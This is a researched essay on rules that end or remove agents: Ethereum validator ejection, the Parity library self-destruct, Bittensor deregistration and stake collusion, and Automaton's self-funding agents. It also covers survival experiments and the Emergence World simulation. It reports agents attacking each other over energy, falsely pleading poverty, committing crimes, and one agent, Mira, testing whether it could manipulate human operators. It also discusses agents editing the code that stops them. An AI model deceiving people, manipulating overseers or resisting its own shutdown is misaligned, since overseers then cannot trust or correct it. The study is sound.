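- **Censorship.** A validator that leaves somebody's transaction out of its block can claim never to have received it. Developers have planned a remedy called inclusion lists, which would make it harder to exclude valid transactions. The Block reports that in November 2026 they were debating whether to drop it in favour of protection against quantum computers.
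- **Consistent collusion.** A majority that agrees on one dishonest version of events and votes for it consistently never signs anything contradictory.

The same limits would be tighter for other agents. Two signed contracts could show that a trading agent sold the same item to two buyers, but no pair of messages could show whether its advice was bad. Designers who want certainty have to restrict automatic termination to a narrow set of offences and deal with the rest another way.

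### The Parity library and the wallets that depended on it

Removing a validator costs its owner a little money and hardly affects anyone else. Ethereum's most damaging case of irreversible termination involved a smart contract, a program that is stored in the ledger and runs when somebody sends it a message. A person gave the command to end it, so no termination rule was involved, but the case shows how far the damage can spread when other programs depend on the one that ends.

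Parity Technologies offered wallets that several owners control jointly. To avoid repeating code in every wallet, Parity put it in one shared contract, the library, which each wallet called. After thieves exploited a flaw in July 2017, Parity published a corrected library on 20 July, but it contained a new flaw. According to Parity's alert, which Crowdfund Insider's *Ethereum Parity Hack May Impact ETH 500,000 or $146 Million* reproduces, anyone could call the library's setup function and become its owner. The law firm Proskauer notes that a user had pointed this out in August and that Parity did not act on the warning.

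On 6 November 2017 a user known as devops199 called the library's setup function, became its owner, and triggered its self-destruct instruction. According to Condon's *Postmortem*, this person was experimenting with the earlier exploit. The wallets still held their ether, but without the library they had no code for sending it. About 513,000 ETH, then worth some $154 million, was stuck, though none had been stolen. The owners could not switch to a new library because the old one's address was fixed in each wallet. *Smart contracts vulnerabilities*, an academic study of the case, observes that developers can hardly update such programs after delivering them.

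The library's code was public, so restoring it was technically easy. In December 2017 Parity proposed letting the creators of destroyed contracts install new code at the old addresses. Hacking Distributed (2017) pointed out that the new code could differ from the code people had inspected and trusted. In February, Phifer, Levy and Youngblom (2018) suggested a standard format for proposals to recover lost funds, without supporting any particular recovery. *EIP-999* followed in April with a much narrower proposal to restore only this library, in a patched version that nobody could take over or destroy.

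Opponents objected more to the precedent than to the patch itself. One participant in the *EIP-999* discussion argued that case-by-case rescues mean picking winners and losers, which invites bribery. Another predicted a split in the network and a move towards central control. Ethereum had already split once, in 2016, after a majority reversed a large theft from an investment fund called The DAO and a minority kept the original ledger.

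Ether holders narrowly rejected the proposal in an informal vote, with 330 votes against, 300 in favour and 9 indifferent, according to Bitcoinist. The proposal's author had not endorsed the vote, and a participant in the debate said Ethereum's process had no way to measure community opinion. The proposal needed broad agreement among the people who run the network and never got it. A later proposal, *Orphaned DELEGATECALL Library Restoration*, probably makes the best case for an exception, on the grounds that the wallet owners neither wrote nor controlled the library and could not have prevented its destruction.

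Ethereum's developers eventually restricted the self-destruct instruction, mainly to prepare for changes in how the ledger stores data. Since the Dencun upgrade of March 2024, which included EIP-6780, the instruction deletes a contract only if it runs in the same transaction that created the contract. Otherwise, it sends the contract's ether away and leaves the code in place. Under that rule, the November 2017 command would not have deleted the library, and the wallets would have kept working.

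## Bittensor: replacing the lowest-scoring model

Ethereum removes a validator for signing contradictory messages or for running low on stake. On Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays AI services in a currency called TAO, a service can lose its place just because the others earned more. The network consists of subnets, each a separate market for one kind of work, such as generating text or images. In *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets*, Maymin (2026) counted 128 active subnets in March 2026 and put the network's payouts at about $1.2 million a day.

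In each subnet, miners do the work, typically by running a model on their own hardware. Validators send requests to the miners and score the answers, unlike Ethereum's validators, which vote on blocks. A subnet owner sets the task and the scoring method. Miners as a group used to receive 41% of the payout, validators 41% and the owner 18%. Since October 2026, according to Bittensor's *Releases*, owners can choose the split as long as miners get at least 33%.

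### How a miner loses its slot

Bittensor's term for removal is deregistration. Learn Bittensor's *Mining in Bittensor*, part of the network's documentation, describes the process:

1. A miner's operator pays a fee to register a key with a subnet. The key receives one of the subnet's 256 slots. Validators can occupy at most 64 of these, which normally leaves 192 for miners.
2. Validators test the miner and submit scores for it.
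3. The network's software combines the scores into a payout for each miner.
4. The payout also serves as the miner's pruning score. Validators have a pruning score too, based on their own earnings.
5. When somebody registers in a full subnet, the software removes the participant with the lowest pruning score and gives its slot to the newcomer. If two are tied, the one that registered earlier goes.

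A newcomer starts with no earnings, so without protection it would be the next participant removed. Each subnet therefore has an immunity period, which is 4,096 blocks by default, or about 13.7 hours. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, give the interval between payouts as 360 blocks, so a newcomer has about eleven rounds to build up earnings before its immunity ends. The subnet's owner can lengthen the period, but this exposes fewer participants to removal and puts each of them at greater risk.

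According to Bittensor's *immunity_period*, if a removal would leave ten or fewer participants without immunity, the software instead removes the lowest-earning participant with immunity. Only the subnet owner's key has permanent immunity.

### Relative and absolute thresholds

Bittensor removes miners based on how they rank against each other, so every new registration in a full subnet removes a miner, even if all of them perform well. Ethereum instead uses an absolute threshold of 16 ETH and ejects no validators if they all stay above it.

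Suppose a subnet has only five slots, miners hold all of them, and the rule about ten unprotected participants does not apply.

| Miner | Correct answers | Share of payout | Time since registration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 97% | 30% | 90 days |
| B | 96% | 26% | 60 days |
| C | 95% | 22% | 45 days |
| D | 94% | 17% | 30 days |
| E | 93% | 5% | 5 hours |

A newcomer, F, registers. E earns the least, but it has almost nine hours of immunity left, so D loses its slot despite answering 94% of requests correctly. If G registers an hour later, E and F are both still immune, so C loses its slot. Two better miners would then have lost their slots while E, the weakest of the original five, remained.

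An absolute rule that removed every miner below 80% would have kept all five, and F would have had to wait for a vacancy. If all five had answered only 60% correctly, the absolute rule would have removed them all, while the relative rule would have kept all five until F arrived and then removed one.

A relative rule makes sense for allocating scarce slots. Nobody has to choose a passing mark, which would soon be out of date as models improve, and established miners have to keep up with new ones. But the rule would be a poor way to catch harmful agents. If twenty miners in a subnet were cheating, one registration would remove at most one of them. If none were cheating, it would still remove a miner, and that removal would be a false positive. The number of removals depends on how many newcomers arrive, and tiny differences in score can determine which miner is removed.

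Bittensor plans an optional scoring system with a shared capacity of 16,000 slots. The additional slots could make removals much rarer in subnets that adopt the system.

### What a removed miner keeps, and what returning costs

A removed miner loses its slot and stops receiving requests and income. The operator keeps the model, the machine, the key and any stake, and can register again. Deregistration is therefore closer to suspension than termination, except that another miner now has the slot and the operator has to pay for a new one. A returning miner gets a new immunity period but has to build up its payout from zero.

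By default, Bittensor leaves a replaced model's key usable but does not refund the registration fee, whereas Ethereum permanently retires a validator's key but returns most of the deposit. Bittensor's fee rises with each registration and falls over time. *Miner collateral*, a guide from the Bittensor data service Taostats, lists the minimum fee on idle subnets as 0.001 TAO, about 35 cents at the March 2026 price.

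Since July 2026, subnet owners have been able to lock up to 95% of the registration fee as collateral, which the miner recovers by earning payouts. The option is off by default. After deregistration, any remaining collateral stays frozen on the key and counts towards the next fee. If the fee is 10 TAO and the subnet locks 80% of it, a miner that has recovered none of its collateral can return with the same key for about 2 TAO, provided prices have not changed. Registering a new key would cost the full 10 TAO, so honest operators have a reason to keep their old identity.

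Bittensor has no command for banning a miner. Validators who decide that a miner is cheating stop scoring it, so its income stops and its collateral stays frozen. If they resume scoring it, it can earn again. Bittensor's *Registration collateral* advises validators to keep a miner's record under its key, because a cheating miner could otherwise clear its record by losing one slot and registering for another.

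The same guide's example does not support its claim that collateral deters cheats better than an ordinary fee. In the example, a cheat pays 10 TAO to register and collects 80 TAO before validators notice. With an ordinary fee, the cheat makes 70 TAO. If 9 TAO of the fee is collateral, and the cheat recovers 0.2 TAO of it for every TAO earned, the cheat gets all 9 TAO back and makes 79 TAO. At the same fee, collateral can only make cheating cheaper. It deters cheating if the owner also raises the fee, which honest miners can accept because they get most of it back. Taostats describes this as the intended use.

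### Removing a whole subnet

Subnets compete for slots too. Learn Bittensor's *Subnet Deregistration*, updated in August 2026, gives a limit of 128 subnets, an immunity period of four months, and at most one removal every two days. If every subnet is immune, the software rejects the new subnet, so immunity is stronger here than for miners. xTAO (2026), a company that runs a validator, announced in June that an upgrade had doubled the limit to 256. Bittensor's own pages contradict this. Its *Root Reborn* (2026) still counted 128 subnets in July.

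When Bittensor removes a subnet, it chooses the one whose token has the lowest average price, excluding subnets still in their immunity period. The price comes from a pool that holds both TAO and the subnet's token. Maymin, who co-owns a project on Bittensor, shows that spending x TAO on the token raises its price by about 2x/T, where T is the amount of TAO in the pool. A purchase of 50 TAO would raise the price by about 10% in a pool of 1,000 TAO and by about 1% in a pool of 10,000.

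The owner of a small subnet could therefore move it out of last place with a fairly small purchase. The owner would have to keep the price up for some time, because the average moves by at most 0.03% of the gap to the current price with each block. At that rate it takes nearly eight hours to close half the gap. Even without manipulation, the price measures how much investors have put in, which may have little to do with how well the miners work.

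Removing a subnet ends every miner's slot at once, including the best miner's. Taostats' *Subnet deregistration* lists the subnet's settings, scores and token among the things the software erases. Token holders receive part of the TAO in the pool. In Taostats' example, the pool contains 100 TAO, investors hold 70 tokens, and the network holds 30. The investors get 70 TAO, and the network takes the other 30 out of circulation. Miners get back any collateral, even if it was frozen. An owner who registered after 1 October 2025 gets no refund of the registration cost.

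The models remain on their operators' machines, but the operators have to find another subnet that can use their work. The owner could presumably start a similar subnet with the same software, but the removal permanently destroys the old token. Since July 2026, a weak subnet has usually lost much of its income before removal, because payouts now shrink sharply when demand is below a level set by the market.

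### Who controls the scores

Bittensor has nothing like Ethereum's two contradictory signatures to prove that a score is wrong. *HadAgent* (2026), a design for another AI network based on a blockchain, calls Bittensor's consensus "fundamentally subjective". Its main safeguard is a limit on high scores. If Sᵢ is validator i's share of the stake, Wᵢⱼ its score for miner j, and Cⱼ the highest score that validators with at least half the stake support, the miner's total is

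Rⱼ = Σ Sᵢ × min(Wᵢⱼ, Cⱼ), summed over all validators.

Each miner's payout is proportional to this total. A validator "supports" a score if it gave the miner that score or a higher one.

Suppose that three validators hold 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake and give a miner 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. Validators with 60% of the stake support a score of at least 0.3, so C is 0.3. The software cuts the 0.9 to 0.3, and the total is 0.26, the same as if the third validator had given 0.3. But if the third validator gives 0 instead, C falls to 0.2 and the total to 0.15, a drop of 42%. The rule is much better at stopping a minority from raising a miner's score than at stopping one from lowering it.

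If validators with more than half the stake all give a miner 0, C is also 0, and the miner earns nothing. Once its immunity expires, it will be among the first removed, and the same validators can register their own miner to trigger the removal and take the slot.

Lui and Sun, of the company FLock.io, measured how few participants could form such a majority. They collected 6.66 million daily records of 121,567 wallets in 64 subnets, from March 2023 to 12 February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake. This is partly because miners need little stake, but among validators alone the richest 1% still held about 66%. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held a majority. The study measures the opportunity for collusion and does not show that anyone colluded. Its data end the day before Bittensor introduced subnet tokens,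 so stake may be more or less concentrated now.

Lui and Sun's second conclusion, that stake largely determines miners' rewards, needs more caution. Rewards correlated at 0.5 to 0.8 with miners' own stake and only at 0.1 to 0.3 with performance, but a miner's own stake does not appear in the payout formula Lui and Sun give. The correlation could arise because successful miners accumulate stake from their earnings. The performance measure also comes from validators' scores, so it does not directly measure the quality of miners' work.

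Lui and Sun propose to ignore any stake above the 88th percentile of wallets. In their data, this raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. A large holder could get around this rule by splitting its stake among many wallets.

Validators who copy scores could concentrate power further. Validators earn more when they agree with the majority, so one can skip the testing and submit other validators' scores. If enough of them copy the same source, one bad judgement becomes the majority view, and the limit on high scores cannot correct it. Lui and Sun mention this "weight copying" but do not measure how common it is.

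Payouts can also stop reflecting the scores. FalconX's *State of Bittensor* (2026), a broker's report, found that 67 of 128 subnets were destroying at least 99% of their miners' rewards on 16 April 2026. Doing so could help a subnet by reducing sales of its token. If a subnet destroys all the rewards, its miners tie at zero, and the one that has been there longest is replaced first.

A removed miner has no formal appeal, but a small group can change the network's rules. According to Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing*, any two of three key holders can pause or upgrade the network without a vote of TAO holders. All three work for the Opentensor Foundation, which has not named them. In June 2026, Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves published a plan to decentralize the protocol fully by about December 2027.

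## Automaton: an agent that stops when its money runs out

Automaton is an open-source agent that pays for its own computing. Sigil Wen's project Conway Research released it on GitHub in February 2026. The definition of an automaton in Conway Research's *Automaton* includes the rule "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." Automaton uses no scores, whereas Bittensor's payouts depend on scores that a few large stakeholders can sway.

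When someone first starts the program, it creates an Ethereum wallet and asks for a name and a "genesis prompt", the instruction that sets the agent's purpose. A language model then runs in a loop. At each turn it is given the agent's identity, balance and history, chooses an action and receives the result. The agent can use stablecoins, cryptocurrencies tied to an ordinary currency such as the dollar, to rent servers, register domain names and pay for model calls. Any income goes into the same wallet. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses its title as the name for AI systems that sustain themselves economically.

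Most of Automaton's parts already existed. As Christopher (2026) explains in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, agents had wallets and a standard for automatic payments, and OpenClaw had popularized agents that wake at set intervals to look for work. Each time an agent wakes, it has to call a model, which costs money. Automaton makes the agent, rather than its owner, pay for those calls.

### Four tiers

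The balance determines which of four tiers the agent is in:

| Tier | What changes |
| --- | --- |
| Normal | The agent uses one of the most capable models and runs its background checks often |
| Low compute | It switches to a cheaper model, slows the checks and drops non-essential tasks |
| Critical | It uses the model as little as possible and looks for any source of income |
| Dead | The balance is zero and the agent stops |

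Conway Research gives no dollar amounts for the middle tiers. An automaton named Fortune Cat enters low-compute mode below $1 and sends distress signals below 10 cents, according to Tiphis's *Surviving as an AI Agent*, a post supposedly written by the agent itself. Anyone who answers such a signal has to judge whether it is true, and agents in the simulated society Emergence World falsely pleaded poverty.

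According to the post, switching to a smaller model cuts costs by about 90%. If an agent spends $3 a day, all of it on model calls, its last dollar lasts eight hours at the normal rate and more than three days at a tenth of that rate. However, the agent must then use a weaker model to find customers, after the stronger model has already failed to find any.

Some descriptions of Automaton mention a one-hour grace period at zero credits. Conway Research's own description does not include one, and Tiphis writes that there is none. An hour would help an agent whose payment was already on its way, but probably not one that still had to find a customer.

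### What "dead" means

In its description of the dead tier, Conway Research specifies only that the agent stops, and does not mention deleting anything. The agent's files include a database, a version history of its changes to its own code, and SOUL.md, an identity document that the agent writes and revises. If the agent runs on its creator's own computer, these files should still be there after the program stops, as they are when an OpenClaw owner kills the process. On a rented server, whether they survive depends on how long the provider keeps a machine that nobody is paying for.

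The wallet and the agent's public registration are entries on a blockchain, so they outlast the program. Whoever has the key can still use the wallet.

The creator also has a command for adding money. Conway Research does not specify whether this revives a dead automaton, but a creator with the files and the key could presumably add funds and restart the program. The automaton would then have been only suspended, despite the phrase "stops existing". Its death would be irreversible by destruction only if the provider wiped the server and nobody had a copy. Whether death is reversible could affect an agent's behaviour, since one argument for Anthropic's promise to keep model weights is that an agent has less reason to resist a stop that preserves its state.

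The creator can keep the agent running indefinitely by topping up its balance. The agent can also edit most of its own code, which may include the code that stops it at zero. Changing that code would achieve little on rented machines, because the companies that supply the server and the model can refuse service without payment. Sterritt wanted a robot's self-destruct controls to be outside its "self" for much the same reason. An automaton running on its creator's computer with a free model would have no such outside check.

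### What a balance measures

In the interview behind TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), Wen argues that computing is finite and costs money, so an agent can sustain itself only by earning. Conway Research's slogan for this is "There is no free existence." Someone with thousands of agents doesn't have to set targets or read logs to find the idle ones, because an agent that nobody pays for runs out of money and stops. A payment is also harder to fake than a score on Bittensor, because it costs the payer money.

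An agent's balance starts with someone else's deposit. An agent with balance B, daily costs c and a smaller daily income r lasts B/(c − r) days. With costs of $3 a day and no income, a $20 deposit lasts just under a week and a $1,000 deposit lasts eleven months. A useless agent can therefore outlast a promising one because its owner is richer. For this reason, Bardo's *Economic Mortality*, a draft specification for a similar agent, rejects using a balance rule alone and adds two other limits on the agent's life.

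The timing of payments can also stop a profitable agent. Suppose the agent with $20 does a job worth $200 and the customer pays after ten days. The agent stops on the seventh day. This is a false positive, and a human manager could have prevented it by lending the agent $10.

### How deployed automatons fared

Nancy (2026) reports in *Criticized by Vitalik Buterin for veering off course, is Automaton's Web4 experiment* that more than 18,000 agents registered within days of the launch on 17 February. Registration does not show that an agent earned anything, and Wen was subsidizing the agents. He told his interviewer that he loaded server credits $1,000 at a time, that agents used them up within minutes, and that he had maxed out his personal credit cards. He was vague about which business ideas worked, saying that successful agents, like human traders, keep their methods secret. He expected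 most agents to fail and a few to do very well.

*An AI Agent Spent $39 and Earned $0. The Engineering Was Real*, by vmxd, gives the most detailed account of a failure. It relays one user's report of running an agent for 14 days. vmxd does not name the software, but the description fits Automaton. The agent completed 276 goals, spent $39.26 on model calls and earned nothing. It spent its time writing unsolicited sales proposals and drafting messages to imaginary prospects. vmxd admired the engineering but concluded that a wallet only lets an agent spend, and that the pressure to survive does not create customers.

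Vitalik Buterin made a similar complaint on 19 February. In a reply to Wen quoted by ForkLog, he wrote that lengthening the distance between AI and human feedback currently means "generating slop instead of solving useful problems for people". He also feared irreversible harm once AI becomes powerful enough to be dangerous. Nader Dabit, formerly of the crypto company Eigen Labs, defended Automaton as an experiment that could be allowed to fail if the idea was bad.

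Fortune Cat's record is hard to assess. After more than 230 hours, it had about $7.61 left and all 371 child agents it had started were dead, though the post describes them as short-lived workers. The post lists "Revenue Models That Actually Work" but gives no income figure, and it ends with a request for tips.

Similar projects have done little better. In *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, samiopenlife reports that an agent that is not an automaton but also has to fund itself spent $2,370 and earned $50. All five of its sales channels had failed within 40 days. Build or Die's *The Graveyard* lists 66 agents that stopped on another platform, most because their deposit ran out and some because users killed them. The list doesn't show how many agents survived.

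These accounts are self-reported or second-hand, so they don't establish a failure rate, but none describes an automaton that covered its own costs.

### Income and harm

Conway Research describes an agent's death from lack of money as physics, not punishment. COAI Research, a group that studies AI safety, replies in its critique *When AI Earns Its Own Existence* that this is a deliberately engineered incentive. COAI has the stronger argument. Computing costs money, but an owner normally pays for it, and Conway Research chose to make the agent's survival depend on paying for its own.

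Income reflects only what customers were willing to pay, not any harm to other people. The rule therefore treats an agent that earns $40 a day by sending a million unwanted messages the same as one that earns $40 a day translating manuals. An agent that maintains free software for thousands of users may earn nothing and stop when its money runs out.

Automaton has a written "constitution" of three laws, which every child agent inherits. The first forbids harm and overrides survival, and the second requires the agent to accept death rather than break the first. COAI Research doubts that an agent in the critical tier would follow these laws, and notes that the project includes no outside tests of this. AEI's *Web 4.0 and the Accountability Vacuum*, a commentary from an American think tank, asks what enforces the constitution once an agent has rewritten its own loop. Conway Research lists the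 constitution as a protected file, but this does not ensure that agents obey it.

Fines could bring an agent's balance closer to a measure of the harm it causes, if somebody detects that harm. If cheating earns an agent $10 and the chance of detection is 5%, the fine must exceed $200 to make cheating unprofitable on average. Fortune Cat could not have paid that from $7.61. Fines deter an agent least when its balance is close to zero, because it has little left to lose, and that is also when it most needs income. Ethereum reduces this problem by taking a large deposit upfront and ejecting validators while they still have 16 ETH.

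### Language models in a world without food

Christopher finds it "somewhat concerning" that Automaton makes survival the goal, and wants controlled tests of the idea. Masumori and Ikegami (2025) had already tried a simple version in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* They put agents in a world modelled on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents compete for food on a grid.

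The grid had 30 × 30 cells. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, and gained 50 when it reached a food source. It died when it ran out of energy. Agents could also send messages, share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The prompt included these rules but no instruction to survive. When food was plentiful, agents reproduced and shared energy without being told to.

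For the scarcity test, Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents side by side with 20 units each and no food. In a second version, they added one sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game. A separate test told an agent to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps and warned that the way led through poison that would soon kill it.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Followed the order into poison |
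| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 83% |

Five of the eight models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. Four models abandoned the treasure in two thirds of trials. When the route was safe, seven of the eight always complied, but GPT-4o-mini complied only 50% of the time. The poison may therefore have little to do with its drop to 33%.

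These results don't support Masumori and Ikegami's claim of "genuine survival instincts." Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests about six trials per model, so GPT-4o's 83% would be five attacks in six trials. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, although Masumori and Ikegami write that larger models are more aggressive.

Role-play could explain much of the behaviour. The prompt contained the words "die" and "kill" and asked for the agent's "thoughts and feelings", and an attack may be how such a story usually continues. Masumori and Ikegami interpret GPT-4o's restraint in the game version as a sign that its earlier attacks were genuine. It could equally mean that the model plays whatever role the prompt suggests. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked equally often in both versions, so neither explanation fits every model.

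Another problem with the poison test is that an agent that turned back may have concluded that dying would not complete the task either. Models that always obeyed made only about half as much progress as they did on the safe route, possibly because the poison killed them before they reached the treasure.

All eight models in the study date from October 2024 to May 2025. Conway Research's list for Automaton includes later ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, so the study doesn't show how a current automaton would behave. It is still relevant to the constitution, because one added sentence nearly stopped GPT-4o's attacks but had no effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro's. This suggests that a written law may restrain some models and not others.

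Outside simulations, agents that talk about starving have so far mostly wasted money. Bernstein's *Agent Lifecycle Model*, a design record for a system of coding agents, counts 138 messages like "STARVING/DYING/FEED ME" from agents that had run out of tasks. One agent posted 283 messages in all and contributed no code.

### Selection by survival

A termination rule can change a population even if no agent has any urge to survive. After many rounds of removal, the remaining agents are mostly those that do well on the metric that triggers termination, for whatever reason.

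Suppose 100 of 1,000 agents mislead their customers. This brings in extra money, so 90% of these agents survive each month, compared with 70% of the honest ones.

| | Start | After 6 months | After 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misleading agents | 100 | 53 | 28 |
| Honest agents | 900 | 106 | 12 |
| Misleading share | 10% | 33% | 69% |

The ratio of misleading to honest agents grew each month by a factor of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, even though no agent became less honest. Replication could speed up this growth. A successful automaton starts a child on a new server, gives it money and writes its genesis prompt, so a method that worked for the parent can pass to the child.

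The same selection can also benefit customers. If the 100 agents were careful translators and customers came back to them more often, careful translators would make up 69% of the population after a year. Customers must be able to judge the work for this to happen, and it works best when they are also the people harmed by mistakes. Selection does harm when customers discover a deception too late, or when the damage falls on people who never bought anything. If survival depends mainly on the size of the deposit, selection favours agents with generous owners and does little to improve the work.

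Masumori and Ikegami are hopeful about this kind of pressure, since agents that respect a society's values might gain more resources and support. COAI Research objects that the argument assumes the customers are human. If automatons mostly sold services to one another, the survivors would be those that other agents paid, and people's preferences would have little influence.

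## Emergence World: death by energy loss and removal by vote

Emergence World is a simulated town of language-model agents. The agents get their money from each other, whereas an automaton gets its money from customers or its owner. The agents can also vote to remove one of the group. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergence World* that their company, Emergence AI, ran five copies of the town for 15 days each, starting in late March 2026.

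Every world began with the same ten characters, each with a fixed name and role, such as Kade the risk researcher and Mira the behaviour analyst. In four of the worlds, a single model ran all ten: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. In the mixed world, Claude ran two characters, GPT-5-mini two, Grok three and Gemini three. The agents had more than 120 tools for moving around, sending messages, keeping diaries, doing research and voting. The software also let them punch each other, steal and set fire to buildings, although the rules prohibited these acts.

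### Two ways to die

Each agent has an energy level between 0 and 100% that falls constantly, and the agent dies when the level reaches zero. It can recharge only at home, and recharging costs ComputeCredits, the town's currency. An agent starts with three credits. To earn more, it presents its recent work at a regular contest, where the other agents vote on who deserves a grant. Agents can also give each other credits or steal them.

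This resembles Automaton's balance rule, but here the other agents control most of the income. An unpopular agent could run out of energy without anybody proposing to remove it. A thief can take up to ten credits at once, so an agent that managed its money well could still die, which would be a false positive. But any agent with a credit to spare can help another stay alive.

Removal by vote starts with a proposal at the town hall. Under the town's constitution, a proposal passes when at least 70% of all agents vote for it. The proposer counts as a vote in favour, so with ten agents alive, the proposer needs six other votes. The Town Hall Administrator, a language model, then carries out the decision, which may be to change the constitution, create an agent or remove one. It also checks proposals beforehand for clarity and duplication, and it never acts on its own initiative.

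No person decides individual cases, and Akkil and colleagues describe no appeal, though the company runs the software and could presumably intervene. The administrator's records are not fully reliable. In the mixed world, it marked a proposal to create a new agent called Lux as implemented, but Lux never appeared. A similar error with a removal could leave an agent running after it had been recorded as dead.

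### Who survived

The crime figures below come from a company post, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*.

| World | Alive at the end | Crimes | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 10 | 0 | None |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | None |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | Seven, one of them probably by vote |
| Grok | 0 | 183 | Ten within about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | Ten within seven days, all from energy loss |

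Akkil and colleagues do not divide the deaths by cause, but all ten GPT-5-mini agents must have run out of energy, because they never voted on any proposal and so no removal could have passed. Emergence AI also attributes their deaths to a failure to take the actions needed for survival.

The causes of death in the Grok world are less certain because its agents did pass a few proposals. According to SAN's *Researchers put chatbots in a simulation*, the agents spent their time hurting each other instead of earning energy. That would make energy loss the main cause, but neither the paper nor the company post gives a breakdown. The company reports one removal by vote without naming the world. It was probably the mixed world, where the causes of the other six deaths are unknown. Akkil and colleagues announce the release of logs that might show how the agents died, but Emergence AI's *Emergence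 World* page on GitHub still listed the full record of tool calls as "coming soon" in June 2026.

Neither rule was very effective against crime. All ten agents in the Gemini world survived despite 683 crimes there, while those in the GPT-5-mini world died after committing two. Agents lose energy when they fail to look after themselves, largely regardless of whether they harm others.

It may not show how strongly a model prioritizes survival either. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, writes that the GPT-5-mini agents forgot to prioritize their own survival, but a small model that struggled to plan with so many tools would behave in much the same way. At least three of the ten agents used only 21% of the standard tools in that world, compared with 73 to 82% in the three worlds that lasted.

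The figures describe one representative run per world. Emergence AI ran each version several times and reports that the broad outcomes were consistent, though the numbers varied. It chose cheaper models to limit the cost of a long experiment. A planned second season would use stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. Akkil and colleagues rightly decline to rank the models on this evidence.

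### The removal of Mira

The best-known death is that of Mira, which voted for its own removal. In a short first-hand account in its post, Emergence AI writes that Mira cast "the decisive vote" after governance and relationships in the town had broken down. Mira described the vote in its diary as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". The paper does not mention the vote.

The post does not name the world, and every world had an agent called Mira. Infobae's *El experimento más extraño con IA* (2026) places the episode in the Gemini world, but all ten agents there were alive at the end of the published run. SAN places it in the mixed world, where Mira also ran on Gemini and seven agents died. SAN's account is almost certainly right, unless the company took the story from one of its other runs.

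Only press accounts describe a removal act. Infobae's *En un experimento fallido, dos agentes de IA se ‘enamoraron’, ‘desilusionaron’* (2026) reports that other agents were worried about the conduct of Mira and Flora, who had declared themselves romantic partners, and passed an "agent removal act" that allowed a 70% majority to eliminate an agent permanently. The town's ordinary rules already permitted this, so the act may have added little. It may have been one of the 15 new constitutional articles the mixed world adopted, but neither the paper nor the company post prints its text.

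Neither gives a tally of the vote or the number of agents alive at the time. That number matters because the 70% rule works differently in a small population. If dead agents no longer count, the rule requires:

| Agents alive | Votes needed | Can the others remove an agent that votes against? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 7 | Yes, if seven of the other nine agree |
| 7 | 5 | Yes, if five of the other six agree |
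| 5 | 4 | Only if all four agree |
| 4 | 3 | Only if all three agree |
| 3 | 3 | No |

With ten agents alive, a decisive vote from Mira would mean that six others also supported its removal. With three alive, the other two could not have removed Mira without its vote. But "decisive" may mean only that Mira's vote was the one that reached the threshold, at which point proposals pass automatically. Another agent might have supplied the missing vote later, so it is hard to tell whether Mira chose to end its operation or joined a majority that was about to end it anyway.

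Mira's conduct gave the other agents a reason to vote for its removal. Akkil and colleagues count 237 punches, thefts and fires in the mixed world, of which Mira committed 102 and Flora 114. (The company's higher total of 352 may include intimidation, which the project's GitHub page lists as a crime.) By conduct alone, Flora was at least as strong a candidate for removal, but neither the paper nor the post reports a vote to remove it.

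Emergence AI calls Mira's vote a "milestone" and an example of an agent voluntarily taking part in its own termination. The diary entry is weak evidence of a motive, because the prompt had encouraged drama from the start. Every agent received a warning about running out of energy ("YOU WILL DIE") and instructions to hug, kiss, flirt and record its deepest convictions in a "soul". The arson tool's description reserved it for a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". The entry may be role-play, as may the attacks in Masumori and Ikegami's study.

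Another possible explanation is that Mira treated its own removal as a social experiment. It was prompted to run such experiments, and Emergence AI reports that Mira had already tested whether its public posts could manipulate the human operators.

Press accounts add details missing from the company's post. Both Infobae articles report signs of guilt and a farewell message to Flora, "see you in the permanent archive". Infobae also describes Mira's virtual body lying on the ground. SAN calls the pair an "AI Bonnie and Clyde" and writes that their romance linked their memory logs. Akkil and colleagues, however, describe relationships only as labels and say that agents share memories through separate tools.

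Mira's records appear to have survived its removal. The platform stores agents' memories, conversations and relationships in a database and logs every action. The company could still quote the diary afterwards. The "permanent archive" may be the town's public archive, where agents publish documents. The removal did not change the weights of Gemini 3 Flash, the model that Mira, Flora and a third agent in the same world all used.

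Emergence AI could therefore probably restart Mira, in which case the removal would be irreversible only under the rules, if at all. Agents can create a new agent by another 70% vote, but the rules do not specify whether it could receive an old agent's memory. Returning under another name would not formally clear Mira's record, because the constitution holds agents responsible across "versions, forks, and identities". On Bittensor, by contrast, a cheater can leave its record behind by registering a new key.

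The other agents also kept records of the dead. Lovely, one of the two agents running on Claude in the mixed world, used 47 virtual bricks to build a five-column monument to agents that had died.

### False pleas of poverty

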